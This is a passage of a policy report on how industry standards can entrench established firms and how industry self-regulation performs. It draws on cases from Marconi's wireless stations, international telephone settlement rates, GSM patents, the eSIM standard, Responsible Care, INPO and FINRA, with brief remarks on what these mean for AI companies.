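A large firm has advantages that don't come from any rule, such as buying parts more cheaply and spreading the cost of a design over more sales. Entrenchment is the extra advantage that would disappear if the rule were removed, where the public would lose little from its removal. Nobody can test this directly, so one has to look for signs. These include who may join the body that writes the rule, who votes when it matters, whose patents a firm needs in order to comply, what a newcomer pays that an established firm does not, and whether customers' prices fell once the rule took effect.

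No single test shows whether a rule is good. Electronics, for example, get cheaper under good rules and bad ones. But a rule that fails several tests is hard to defend. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, describe a 1986 Japanese safety standard for skis. Japan's young ski industry had asked for the standard, the committee behind it excluded foreign makers, and none of their skis complied. The official reason for the standard was that Japanese snow was different. Japan dropped it after American and European governments started a trade dispute, but by then the ski season was nearly over.

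The newcomer's costs need the most care, because almost any rule costs a small firm more per sale than a large one. Suppose a new rule requires every phone maker to spend $2 million on tests, and each maker earns $30 per phone before that expense.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Phones sold | 10 million | 50,000 |
| Profit before the rule | $300 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost of the tests per phone | $0.20 | $40 |
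| Profit after the rule | $298 million | Loss of $0.5 million |

At a profit of $30 per phone, a maker has to sell about 66,700 phones to cover the $2 million cost of the tests, so the small firm closes. If two such firms close and their 100,000 customers move to the large firm, it earns another $3 million. After paying $2 million for its own tests, it is $1 million better off under the rule. A large firm's support for an expensive rule is therefore weak evidence that it wants to serve the public.

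Suppose $0.5 million of the programme checks that a phone can reach the emergency services, and the other $1.5 million checks features that only the established firms want. Without those extra checks, the small firm pays $10 a phone, keeps a profit of $1 million and stays in business. The emergency test still costs it 200 times as much per phone as it costs the large firm, but that difference is an effect of scale and the test benefits the public, whereas the extra $1.5 million entrenches the established firms. A small AI developer facing a fixed-price safety audit would be in much the same position as the small phone maker.

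Rule-makers can also cut the burden without dropping a test, for instance by accepting one laboratory's results everywhere. Büthe and Mattli note that car makers must run separate crash tests for American and European regulators because the regulators use different dummies.

### Marconi's coast stations

Guglielmo Marconi's company was the first to run wireless telegraphy as a business. By 1903 ships could exchange messages with one another and with the shore, usually over 30 to 40 miles. The company's stations served only ships that carried its own sets. Lloyd's of London, which had signal stations in many countries, had agreed to use only Marconi equipment and not to communicate with ships that used other makes.

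In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a liner with a German wireless set. *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903) recounts that the Marconi station on the Isle of Wight began to communicate with the ship, but refused to take a message when it found that the ship carried a rival's equipment. The emperor invited other governments to a conference, and delegates from nine countries met in Berlin in August 1903.

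Waterbury, one of the American delegates, summarises both sides. Marconi's supporters held that the company led the world, had beaten its rivals fairly, and would have to give worse service if it took messages from inferior sets. They also thought it was too early to regulate a new invention. Opponents replied that Marconi had refused to enter its equipment in comparative trials, and that it wanted a monopoly over both messages and equipment, whereas a cable company sold only messages.

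The technical argument turned out to be weak. At a second conference in 1906, the American delegation reported that the US Navy had used eight different systems together for three years and was satisfied with the results. The company's stronger complaint was that it had paid for its stations and rivals would now benefit from them. But the governments' proposals let each coast station charge for every message it handled, so when a ship used a rival's set, the company would have lost the sale of the set but still earned money from the ship's messages. Italy thought the company deserved compensation, and Britain suggested a surcharge on messages from rival sets. The other delegations rejected both ideas.

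The 1903 conference imposed no obligations. Its final text, printed in *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), only proposed that governments consider requiring coast stations to serve all ships. Britain and Italy had reservations even about that. Britain's delegates explained that the Post Office's monopoly did not cover messages to ships outside territorial waters, so Britain would need a new law. Italy had a fourteen-year contract with Marconi.

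In 1906, 27 countries signed a convention that made the duty to answer binding between ship and shore. To get Britain's signature, the convention let a government exempt particular coast stations if it opened others nearby that served everyone, according to Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*. The duty of ships to answer one another went into a separate agreement, which 21 countries signed and Britain and Italy did not. Tower reports that the chief British delegate promised to fight that proposal "tooth and nail". Italy also reserved the right to delay ratification until its Marconi contracts ended, according to the text in Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*.

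To prevent an obvious way around the rules, one clause of the convention allowed a system that couldn't communicate with others only if this was due to the system's nature, not to a device added to block communication.

The convention took effect in July 1908. A third conference, held in London in 1912, three months after the Titanic sank, extended the duty to messages between ships. Marconi's exclusion of other makers' sets failed the tests badly, since a shipowner who used one could not buy access to Marconi's stations at any price. But the governments that ended the exclusion also had firms to protect. Germany's wireless makers had just merged into Telefunken, which needed coast stations that would communicate with its sets.

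### The price of a foreign phone call

Unlike Marconi, telephone companies connected to everyone, but they charged heavily for it. For most of the twentieth century each country had one telephone carrier, usually a state department, and each pair of carriers agreed on an "accounting rate" for each minute of calls between them. The carrier in the caller's country collected the money and paid the other carrier half the accounting rate, called the settlement rate, for completing the call.

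Suppose the accounting rate is $1, Americans make 100 million minutes of calls to a country, and people there make 60 million minutes of calls back. The American carrier pays 50 cents a minute, half the accounting rate, for the difference of 40 million minutes, or $20 million. If completing a call costs 10 cents a minute, $16 million of that is profit for the foreign carrier. The American carrier can't switch to a cheaper one, because nobody else can deliver calls in that country.

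*International Settlement Rates* (1997), by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes how far prices had moved from costs. American callers paid an average of 88 cents a minute for international calls and 13.5 cents for domestic long-distance calls, although the facilities cost almost the same. In 1996 American carriers paid foreign carriers $5.4 billion more than they received, twice the 1990 figure. The FCC estimated that at least 70 percent of this, or about $3.8 billion, was above cost. *Model-Based Price Standards for Terminating International Traffic* (Galbi, 1997), by an FCC economist, adds that rates varied widely between similar countries and that most countries kept theirs secret.

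The problem was a little smaller than the deficit suggests, because some of the deficit came from foreign callers avoiding their own countries' monopolies. Through "callback" services, a customer in a country where calls were expensive could have an American company ring back, so the call counted as American.

The carriers had promised to reform the system themselves. In 1992 an ITU committee recommended that they bring the rates close to cost within five years. This restraint rule had no penalty, and every carrier that received more than it paid had a reason to wait. By 1997 the FCC described progress as slow at best.

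The FCC had no power over foreign carriers, so it capped what American carriers could pay them at 15 cents a minute for rich countries, 19 cents for middle-income countries and 23 cents for poor ones. The deadlines ranged from one year for the richest countries to five years for those with less than one phone line per hundred people. The caps were still usually well above cost. Most of the 120 or so comments on the plan came from foreign carriers and governments, many of which accepted the aim but wanted the ITU to pursue it.

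Cable & Wireless, a British company with telephone monopolies in several small countries, sued along with others, and an appeals court upheld the caps in 1999. In *Cable & Wireless PLC v. FCC*, the court described another danger. A foreign monopoly could open its own phone company in the United States and charge it the same high settlement rate as other American carriers. The subsidiary's payments would go to its parent, while its competitors' payments would be a real expense, so it could undercut them.

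Poor countries had the best argument against the caps, because settlement payments brought in foreign currency and helped build their networks. But the money came from people phoning home, many of them migrants, and nobody guaranteed that carriers would spend it on new lines. The foreign carriers were also right that American companies shared the blame for high prices. Hong Kong's carrier had lowered its rate, yet American prices for calls to Hong Kong had gone up. The FCC conceded that the American market needed more competition.

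In February 1997, 69 countries agreed at the World Trade Organization to open their telephone markets. FindLaw's *New FCC Order Liberalizes the International Settlement Rate Rules for Telecommunication Carriers* reports that settlement rates fell substantially where new companies began competing with the old monopolies. The caps on these rates and the trade agreement took effect within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell which lowered rates more. The caps probably mattered most where the monopolies survived, because callers there had few other sources of relief.

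### The proposal of 2012

By 2012 many of the old monopolies were private companies selling internet access, and their European association, ETNO, tried to bring a version of the settlement system to the internet. The ITU was about to revise its telecommunication treaty at a conference in Dubai, and ETNO thought the treaty was a suitable place for its principles because it was the only global one on the subject. Under the proposed text, quoted by the law firm news service Out-Law, operators would negotiate agreements for "fair compensation" that respected, where appropriate, "the principle of sending party network pays".

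On the telephone, the person who starts a call causes the cost, and that person's carrier pays. On the internet, someone who clicks on a video sends a few kilobytes and receives hundreds of megabytes. If the "sending party" paid, the video company would therefore pay the viewer's operator. Because that operator is the only route to its subscribers, as a telephone monopoly was to the people in its country, it could demand more than the cost of delivery.

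ETNO argued that operators needed an adequate return to build faster networks. It also said that some networks already paid others for connections, and that it only wanted to stop governments from banning such deals. The text left prices to negotiation, so it was milder than its critics sometimes suggested, but companies don't need a treaty to recommend deals they make voluntarily.

BEREC (2012), the body of European telecommunications regulators, warned that ETNO's proposal could limit access to content and widen the digital divide. It also thought the proposal conflicted with the internet's design, because operators wanted managed connections between endpoints, as in the telephone network, while the internet owed its success to simplicity and decentralisation (quoted in LIRNEasia, *BEREC trashed charging proposal of ETNO*, 2012). The Internet Society complained that nobody had produced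 a detailed economic analysis showing any benefit (iTnews, *EU telcos seek end to settlement-free peering*).

The proposal would also have done badly on the test of how much a newcomer must pay. Google could afford to negotiate with hundreds of operators, but a new video service could not, so the rule might have entrenched the companies that the operators wanted to charge.

*European Telecom Operators' Proposals Run Aground at WCIT* (Ermert, 2012) reported that European governments left the idea out of their joint position in October. The treaty the Dubai conference adopted in December did not include it either. When the operators were state departments, they voted in the ITU as governments. ETNO could submit papers, but it needed a state to put them forward, and its members' governments declined. The operators revived the idea in 2022 as a "fair share" payment from the largest content companies,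 and the European Commission consulted on it in 2023.

### Patents in the GSM standard

The rules for GSM, the digital mobile phone standard that European telephone administrations began planning in 1982, both entrenched established firms and benefited the public. A patent is "essential" to a standard if nobody can build a compliant product without using the invention. A firm that owns an essential patent can therefore keep competitors out of the whole market, even if it invented only a small part of the technology.

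Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits, in *Intellectual property rights and standardization*, explain that the designers of GSM paid close attention to patents, mainly so that no single owner could block the standard. Even so, by the late 1990s some two dozen companies held about 140 patents essential to the standard, and Motorola held the most. The operators had tried to make suppliers license their patents free of royalties as a condition of winning contracts. Motorola refused, and instead exchanged licences with a few companies whose patents it wanted.

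Exchanges of this kind favour firms that already own patents. Suppose ten firms each hold essential patents and each asks for 1 percent of a $200 phone's price. The ten swap licences and pay one another nothing, but a newcomer without patents must pay them a total of $20 a phone. If the usual profit on a phone is less than $20, the newcomer stays out, though nobody has formally excluded it. A patent owner can also refuse to license at any price.

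*Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) examines how patents and alliances shaped the industry, and shows one company with a strong patent position deciding who could enter. By the mid-1990s Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel had most of the market for GSM equipment, while Japanese makers, strong in most other electronics, had little of it. Patents were only part of the reason, since several of the five had also been selling exchanges to European telephone administrations for decades and had engineers on the standards committees from the start.

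Customers still benefited, because an operator could buy base stations from one maker and phones from another, and a subscriber could use the same phone abroad. GSM passed a billion users in 2004, and the economies of scale reached people whom no telephone company had served. In 2005 the operators' association chose Motorola to supply a phone for less than $40 to networks in poorer countries. Phones would have become cheaper under any standard because chips were getting cheaper, but a maker with a billion potential customers can spread its costs much further than one serving a single country.

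GSM passes the test of prices but fails the tests of patents and newcomers' costs. The best remedy would have been to keep the standard and change the licensing. In 1994 the European standards institute responsible for GSM adopted a policy under which members disclose essential patents and undertake to license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. This made it harder to refuse a license outright, but the institute did not define a fair price, and companies have been suing one another over the price ever since.

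### The embedded SIM

A SIM card identifies a phone to its network. An embedded SIM, or eSIM, does the same job on a chip inside the phone, so the phone's owner can change networks by downloading a new "profile" instead of getting a new card. This threatens operators, because customers who can leave easily expect better prices. The GSMA, the association of more than 750 mobile operators, developed the technical standard.

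*GSMA Business Review Letter Request* (Delrahim, 2019), a November 2019 letter from the head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, calls the process by which the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, wrote its eSIM standard "deeply flawed". Phone makers could join the GSMA and take part in the work, but only operators could be full members or sit on its board. A committee of operators set the requirements before other companies began any design work. A mixed group then voted by simple majority, and two committees of operators supervised the work and approved the result.

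The operators used this control to add rules that were not needed for downloading a profile. Every compliant phone had to include a feature that let an operator lock it to one network. Phones could not switch automatically to the network with the best signal or price, or use two profiles at once, such as one for work and one for private calls. The department accepted that two active profiles raised technical difficulties. After North American operators lost a vote on a tougher lock, they used their regional group to start a separate process, without phone makers, to make that lock compulsory in North America.

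The emails show that the GSMA's staff saw serving its members as their job. One executive assured an American operator that "we will always support members first". Another listed the restrictions that phone makers had accepted and wrote that very few would have got through in any other forum.

The standard was formally voluntary, but operators sold most of the phones in the United States. They also controlled a certification body, and until the department objected, its members had to agree not to distribute uncertified phones. Once that body tested for the GSMA's standard, a phone maker that ignored the standard risked losing its main sales channel. The association therefore had the kind of enforcement power SWIFT has, but only through its members' shops.

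The GSMA proposed a new procedure, AA.35. Any member can now join the groups that draft standards. If a group can't reach consensus, a proposal needs 71 percent of the vote. Final approval needs a majority of the operators and, separately, a majority of the other companies, so neither side can outvote the other. Members can appeal to an independent panel, and the operators can't change the procedure on their own.

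The department said it did not intend to challenge the procedure, but would watch how it worked. It never took the case to court. Next TV's *Justice Ends GSMA eSIM Standards Investigation* quotes the GSMA's statement that the letter showed conclusively that the agency "found no violation of antitrust laws". The letter hardly reads like an acquittal, but no judge ruled on the evidence. The next version of the standard, published in 2022, allowed a phone to use more than one profile at once, which is some evidence that the change in voting mattered.

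### The defence of writing standards together

The GSMA's critics did not want phone makers to stop cooperating with operators. Without a common method, an eSIM made for one network might not have worked on another. Delrahim accepts that a joint standard spared the industry a "standards war" and that such cooperation often helps consumers. Büthe and Mattli give older examples. When much of central Baltimore burned at the start of the twentieth century, fire crews came from as far away as New York but mostly stood and watched, because their hoses didn't fit the city's hydrants. Standard containers later did much to reduce the cost of long-distance shipping, since ports could move a whole box from ship to train without unpacking it.

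Established firms also have to help set standards, because they know how the equipment works and a standard can fail if they refuse to adopt it. The record of OSI suggests that even a closed group may be better than a committee so open that it never finishes.

These are good reasons for operators to agree on how a phone downloads a profile, but they don't explain why the agreement should also cover locks. Delrahim's test is whether a provision is needed for interoperability, innovation or some other benefit to consumers that firms can't achieve separately. Anything else should be left to bargaining between individual operators and phone makers, where a maker refused by one operator can try another. The test is easier to apply to message formats than to safety rules, because a safety rule nearly always limits what customers can buy, and someone has to judge whether the protection is worth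 it.

### Who shapes private standards

Single cases can mislead, since regulators investigate the worst ones. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain about product standards, most of which come from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission. About a third of the firms replied, giving 1,385 responses from makers of chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel.

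Surveyed firms that had managed to change a draft standard gave early involvement as the leading reason for their success. Among them, 73 percent of American firms and 79 percent of European ones called it important or very important. Early involvement matters because a draft becomes more specific at each stage, and the committee doesn't reopen settled questions unless members reject the whole draft. A firm that first hears of a standard at the public comment stage can argue about details, but the scope is already fixed.

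By the comment stage, 83 percent of European firms typically knew that a standard was coming, compared with less than 70 percent of American firms. Büthe and Mattli attribute this difference to how each side organises standards at home. A European country usually has one national body, which passes on news from Geneva and settles on a single position. The United States has several hundred competing bodies that sell their standards and reserve information for paying members. Accordingly, 93 percent of European firms thought standards should be developed primarily at the international level, and only 52 percent of American firms agreed.

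Government power seemed to matter little. About two thirds of American firms said they rarely asked the Commerce Department for help. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli (2011) conclude that influence depends on whether a country's standards bodies provide timely information and speak with one voice. Their summary in The Regulatory Review describes the reverse pattern in accounting, where American institutions are well organised for financial rules and American interests usually prevail.

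The survey also found that a firm's size had no effect on how often it took part, once the researchers controlled for other influences. One of those influences was whether the firm's employees had served on a standards committee before. Firms pay for the travel and engineers' time that this service requires, so a large firm can afford more of it. If size helps mainly by letting firms buy committee experience, comparing firms with equal experience will miss the effect. The survey could not include firms that a standard had already driven out of business.

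## Safety promises, regulators and statutory backing

The Justice Department got the GSMA to change how it wrote eSIM rules without suing, because everyone involved knew that it could sue. Governments can use the same kind of pressure to make firms follow their industry's safety rules. State backing is support from public law or a public regulator that makes a private body's rules harder to ignore. It ranges from a vague threat of legislation to a statute that makes membership compulsory. In the United States, chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have all written rules to restrain themselves, with very different amounts of state backing.

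| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Stockbroking |
| Began in the US | 1989 | 1979 | 1939, under another name |
| Who must join | Members of the trade association | Nobody by law, but every operator belongs | Nearly every brokerage, by law |
| Who checks | The firms themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | Its own staff and engineers from other plants | Its own examiners |
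| Harshest penalty | Expulsion from the association | Dearer insurance and a word to the regulator | A ban from the industry |
| The state's part | A threat to regulate | A regulator that can close the plant | An agency that approves the rules and hears appeals |

### How a threat of regulation works

Suppose ten firms pollute a river, and a law to stop them would cost each firm $5 million a year. Legislators won't pass the law if six of the firms cut their pollution voluntarily, at a cost of $3 million each. Each of the six stays in because, if it dropped out, the law would pass and it would pay $5 million instead of $3 million. The other four pay nothing. The economists Dawson and Segerson showed in 2008 that a voluntary scheme can survive this way even though some firms leave the cost to others.

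The arrangement fails if legislators lose interest, because the six firms are then paying $3 million to avoid a law that nobody would pass. The firms can also avoid the law without cutting their pollution, so long as legislators believe they have cut it.

A trade association can often detect breaches better than a government can, since its engineers know what a badly run plant looks like. In the safety-testing example from the first section, it can raise p, the chance of detection, but it has much more trouble raising F, the penalty, because members can resign. Competition law is another obstacle. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, Pitofsky warned that rivals can use self-regulation to damage competitors they fear they can't beat in the market, though he also wanted courts to leave room for well-intended schemes. An association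 that fines or boycotts a competitor for breaches therefore risks a lawsuit. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulation for AI companies, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on it.

Governments can fine a firm or close it, but they often don't know where to look for problems. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and the loss of a licence at the top. They argued that a regulator with a severe penalty available can rely mostly on persuasion, because firms know that penalties will follow if it fails. On this view, a private body can do the persuading as long as someone else can impose the penalty.

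Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, reviewed the evidence on voluntary environmental programmes, mostly government-run ones. They count perhaps 200 of these in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Studies that detect any effect usually find a small one, and the programmes do best where mandatory regulation is a real possibility.

### The chemical industry's promise

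In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical producers adopted the principles of Responsible Care the following year, and the American industry's association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership in 1989. Associations in more than sixty countries have since copied it. Nash, who has studied such codes across American industries, observes that trade associations impose them only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted. The chemical industry was one such case, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People who lived away from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered when others were careless.

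According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which covered matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning and together contained more than a hundred management practices. The codes required effort rather than results. For example, a member had to have a programme for continually reducing its waste, but it chose its own target, and a drive to save office paper might have counted. Each year the firm graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the form.

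The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never did. One of its directors described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on embarrassment, mostly at meetings where executives discussed who was falling behind. In Canada the association did somewhat more, and from the early 1990s it sent teams that included people from outside the industry to inspect members.

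### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox could check the results because American law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. Over that time, the number of firms in the programme rose from 130 to 160, and these firms owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does much more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

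King and Lenox found that large firms and firms with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were more likely to join the association. They measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong. An association that doesn't screen its members should expect this, because membership is worth most to firms with something to hide.

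Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After the programme started in 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, and members by less than 2. On the measure that adjusts for size and line of business, members also improved more slowly than other firms, by about a tenth of the normal year-to-year variation.

That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record inside and outside the programme, but few firms had switched, so this test could not show much. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier, or may already have made the cheap improvements. The study is good evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed it down.

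Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003, using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that at least one programme attracted the heavier polluters and another attracted cleaner firms. The programmes that avoided an influx of polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules. The threat of expulsion is a plausible explanation, since a heavy polluter gains nothing from joining a programme that will publicly expel it. But with only four programmes, any other difference between them could explain the pattern equally well.

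The hardest problem for all these studies is that firms choose whether to join. A firm that finds pollution expensive to cut may join for protection, and its slow progress then looks like the programme's fault. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that would push a plant into the programme without directly affecting its emissions. They used pressure on the firm's other plants. If Dow Chemical faces pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company may join Responsible Care, making its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They also used whether a firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed.

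This early version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no significant effect overall, with a plausible range from a 2 percent cut in pollution per employee to a 12 percent increase. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so on that estimate joining cancelled about four years of cuts.

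The estimate changed enough between versions to warrant some caution. The method also assumes that firms don't transfer cleaner technology between plants, though large chemical companies presumably do. Still, neither version found that the programme had reduced pollution.

The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from a paper by the same two economists. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When members were instead matched with similar non-members, the figure was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which is still a worthwhile reduction.

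The two findings are compatible. An explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, so a manager who learns at an association meeting how to prevent one will usually act on it. Routine emissions mostly harm a plant's neighbours, so the manager has less reason to reduce them. Responsible Care seems to have worked when members mainly needed information, but failed when they had to give something up.

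The programme may also have worked as public relations. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) found that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. Members had been trying to protect a shared reputation, and they could do that without cutting their emissions. The programme therefore had the same weakness as the river example.

### Outside certification

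The association accepted some of the criticism. In 2002 it announced that members would need certificates from outside auditors, and this became compulsory in 2005. If a lack of checks had been the only problem, members should then have started to do better than other firms.

Two studies used data from 1996 to 2010 to test whether third-party certification led to improvement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no detectable effect on the chance or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest effect.

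Andrew King was more hopeful in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business. He credited the industry with changing the programme's leadership and setting up a system to discipline laggards. He also reported new evidence that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduce toxic waste. These findings could all be true, because the auditors certify that a company has a management system, which does not oblige it to emit less. The company also hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

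The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants are under outside audit and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. But emissions also fell across the whole industry in the 1990s, and members deserved no special credit for that decline.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

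After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every American operator joined.

Roughly every two years, an INPO team spends about two weeks at each plant. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies, who watch shifts at work, follow maintenance jobs and interview staff. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but once a year it has told the industry's chief executives how every plant did, at a closed meeting. A chief executive with a failing plant has to sit among people whose own businesses depend on that plant not melting down. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, centres on this dependence.

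Insurance costs add to the pressure created by embarrassment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, requires plants to carry property insurance, and its *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (1988) records that the NRC had recently increased the required amount. The industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and considers their grades when it sets premiums. The law does not require companies to join INPO, but a company that left would have trouble meeting the insurance requirement.

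Rees also credited the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox), with a large part in INPO's success. INPO's evaluators can be frank because their reports stay private, and operators listen because the NRC can close a plant. King and Lenox add that INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

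### Peach Bottom

Rees's best-known example is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had worried about it for years. Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, quotes a private letter, apparently from January 1986, in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". INPO's staff had listed 431 shortcomings there, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. Pate predicted that nothing would change unless the company's most senior managers got involved.

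In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators in the control room had been sleeping on shift and at times left the room unattended. According to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), a paper by the NRC's senior official, the NRC ordered the plant on 31 March to shut down, after its investigators had confirmed the reports.

On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote again, this time to a committee of the company's board. He attacked the company's management and its reorganisation plan, and asked the company to make the letter public. John Austin, its president, forwarded a copy to the NRC at the end of the month, with a covering note saying that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988). Austin and the chairman both left their jobs that year. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed on a power company (NRC 1988).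 Peach Bottom did not restart until 1989.

Peer pressure only partly explains why the board acted, though people often tell the story that way. Pate's letter did go further than the NRC was likely to go. A regulator can find that operators were asleep, but it is awkward for a public official to tell a private company that its top managers should go. However, Pate's earlier letter had achieved little, and the second arrived when the plant had been closed for nine months and the company was paying for replacement power every day. The NRC's shutdown gave the board a reason to act on INPO's diagnosis.

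### How good the evidence for INPO is

American nuclear plants did improve. In 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the early 2000s less than once a year. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from under 60 percent of their maximum to about 90 percent.

It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, almost every firm in a concentrated industry joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The NRC also rewrote many of its own rules after 1979, and operators had learned a lot from the accident. The system is also fallible. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The hole had been growing for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

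### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

Nuclear operators learned from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 that a reactor accident in another country could damage them too. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Getting Soviet and Western engineers into each other's control rooms was a considerable achievement, and every commercial operator in the world joined.

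WANO copied INPO's method of sending teams of visiting engineers and writing confidential reports, but it lacked most of what made operators act on INPO's reports. Plants hosted reviews voluntarily, and WANO long aimed to review each one every six years. By about 2010 it had reviewed every station at least once. No worldwide regulator could close a plant, and no single insurer set premiums by WANO's findings. The members were also less alike than American utilities. Many were state companies whose managers answered to a minister, so a foreign chief executive's disapproval had little effect on them. WANO's reviewers looked mainly at how people ran a plant, not at whether its design could survive a flood.

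That last gap mattered on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tepco, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not built a higher wall. A commission of Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulator had been too close to the companies. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the companies had little to fear from it.

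WANO's members agreed to changes at a meeting in Shenzhen that October. Reviews would happen every four years, with a follow-up visit in between, and would cover emergency plans, severe accidents and some design issues. WANO would also review companies' head offices, and new reactors before they started up. In 2012 Japan's operators set up their own body, modelled on INPO, and the government created a more independent regulator.

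These changes brought WANO's checks closer to INPO's in frequency and scope. That probably makes WANO more useful to operators that want to improve, but the changes did much less about operators that don't. WANO's reports remain confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of its recommendations members ignore.

### Stockbrokers and the SEC

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has more than 3,000 member firms, is a national body, but this report includes it because AI companies have taken it as a model. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1939 under a 1938 law. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

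Congress at first gave brokerages a financial reason to join the NASD. The 1938 law let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A brokerage could stay out, but it then had to buy at the same price as the public, which left it little profit. Since 1983, the law has required nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join.

Thomas (2026), a law student who wants a body like FINRA for AI, describes how FINRA works now in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA drafts rules on matters such as customer protection, record-keeping and staff supervision. It publishes substantial changes for comment, and these need the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also requires that most of FINRA's directors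 come from outside the industry. FINRA's income, about $1.3 billion a year, comes from industry fees.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand documents and testimony. It can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it, or permanently bar it or its employees. A penalised broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood, a share-trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million more.

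How well this protects customers is disputed. The economists Egan, Matvos and Seru found in 2019 that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but many of those soon found work at another firm in the industry. But researchers could learn this only because FINRA publishes advisers' records, which neither INPO nor WANO does for its plants.

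### The missing odd eighths

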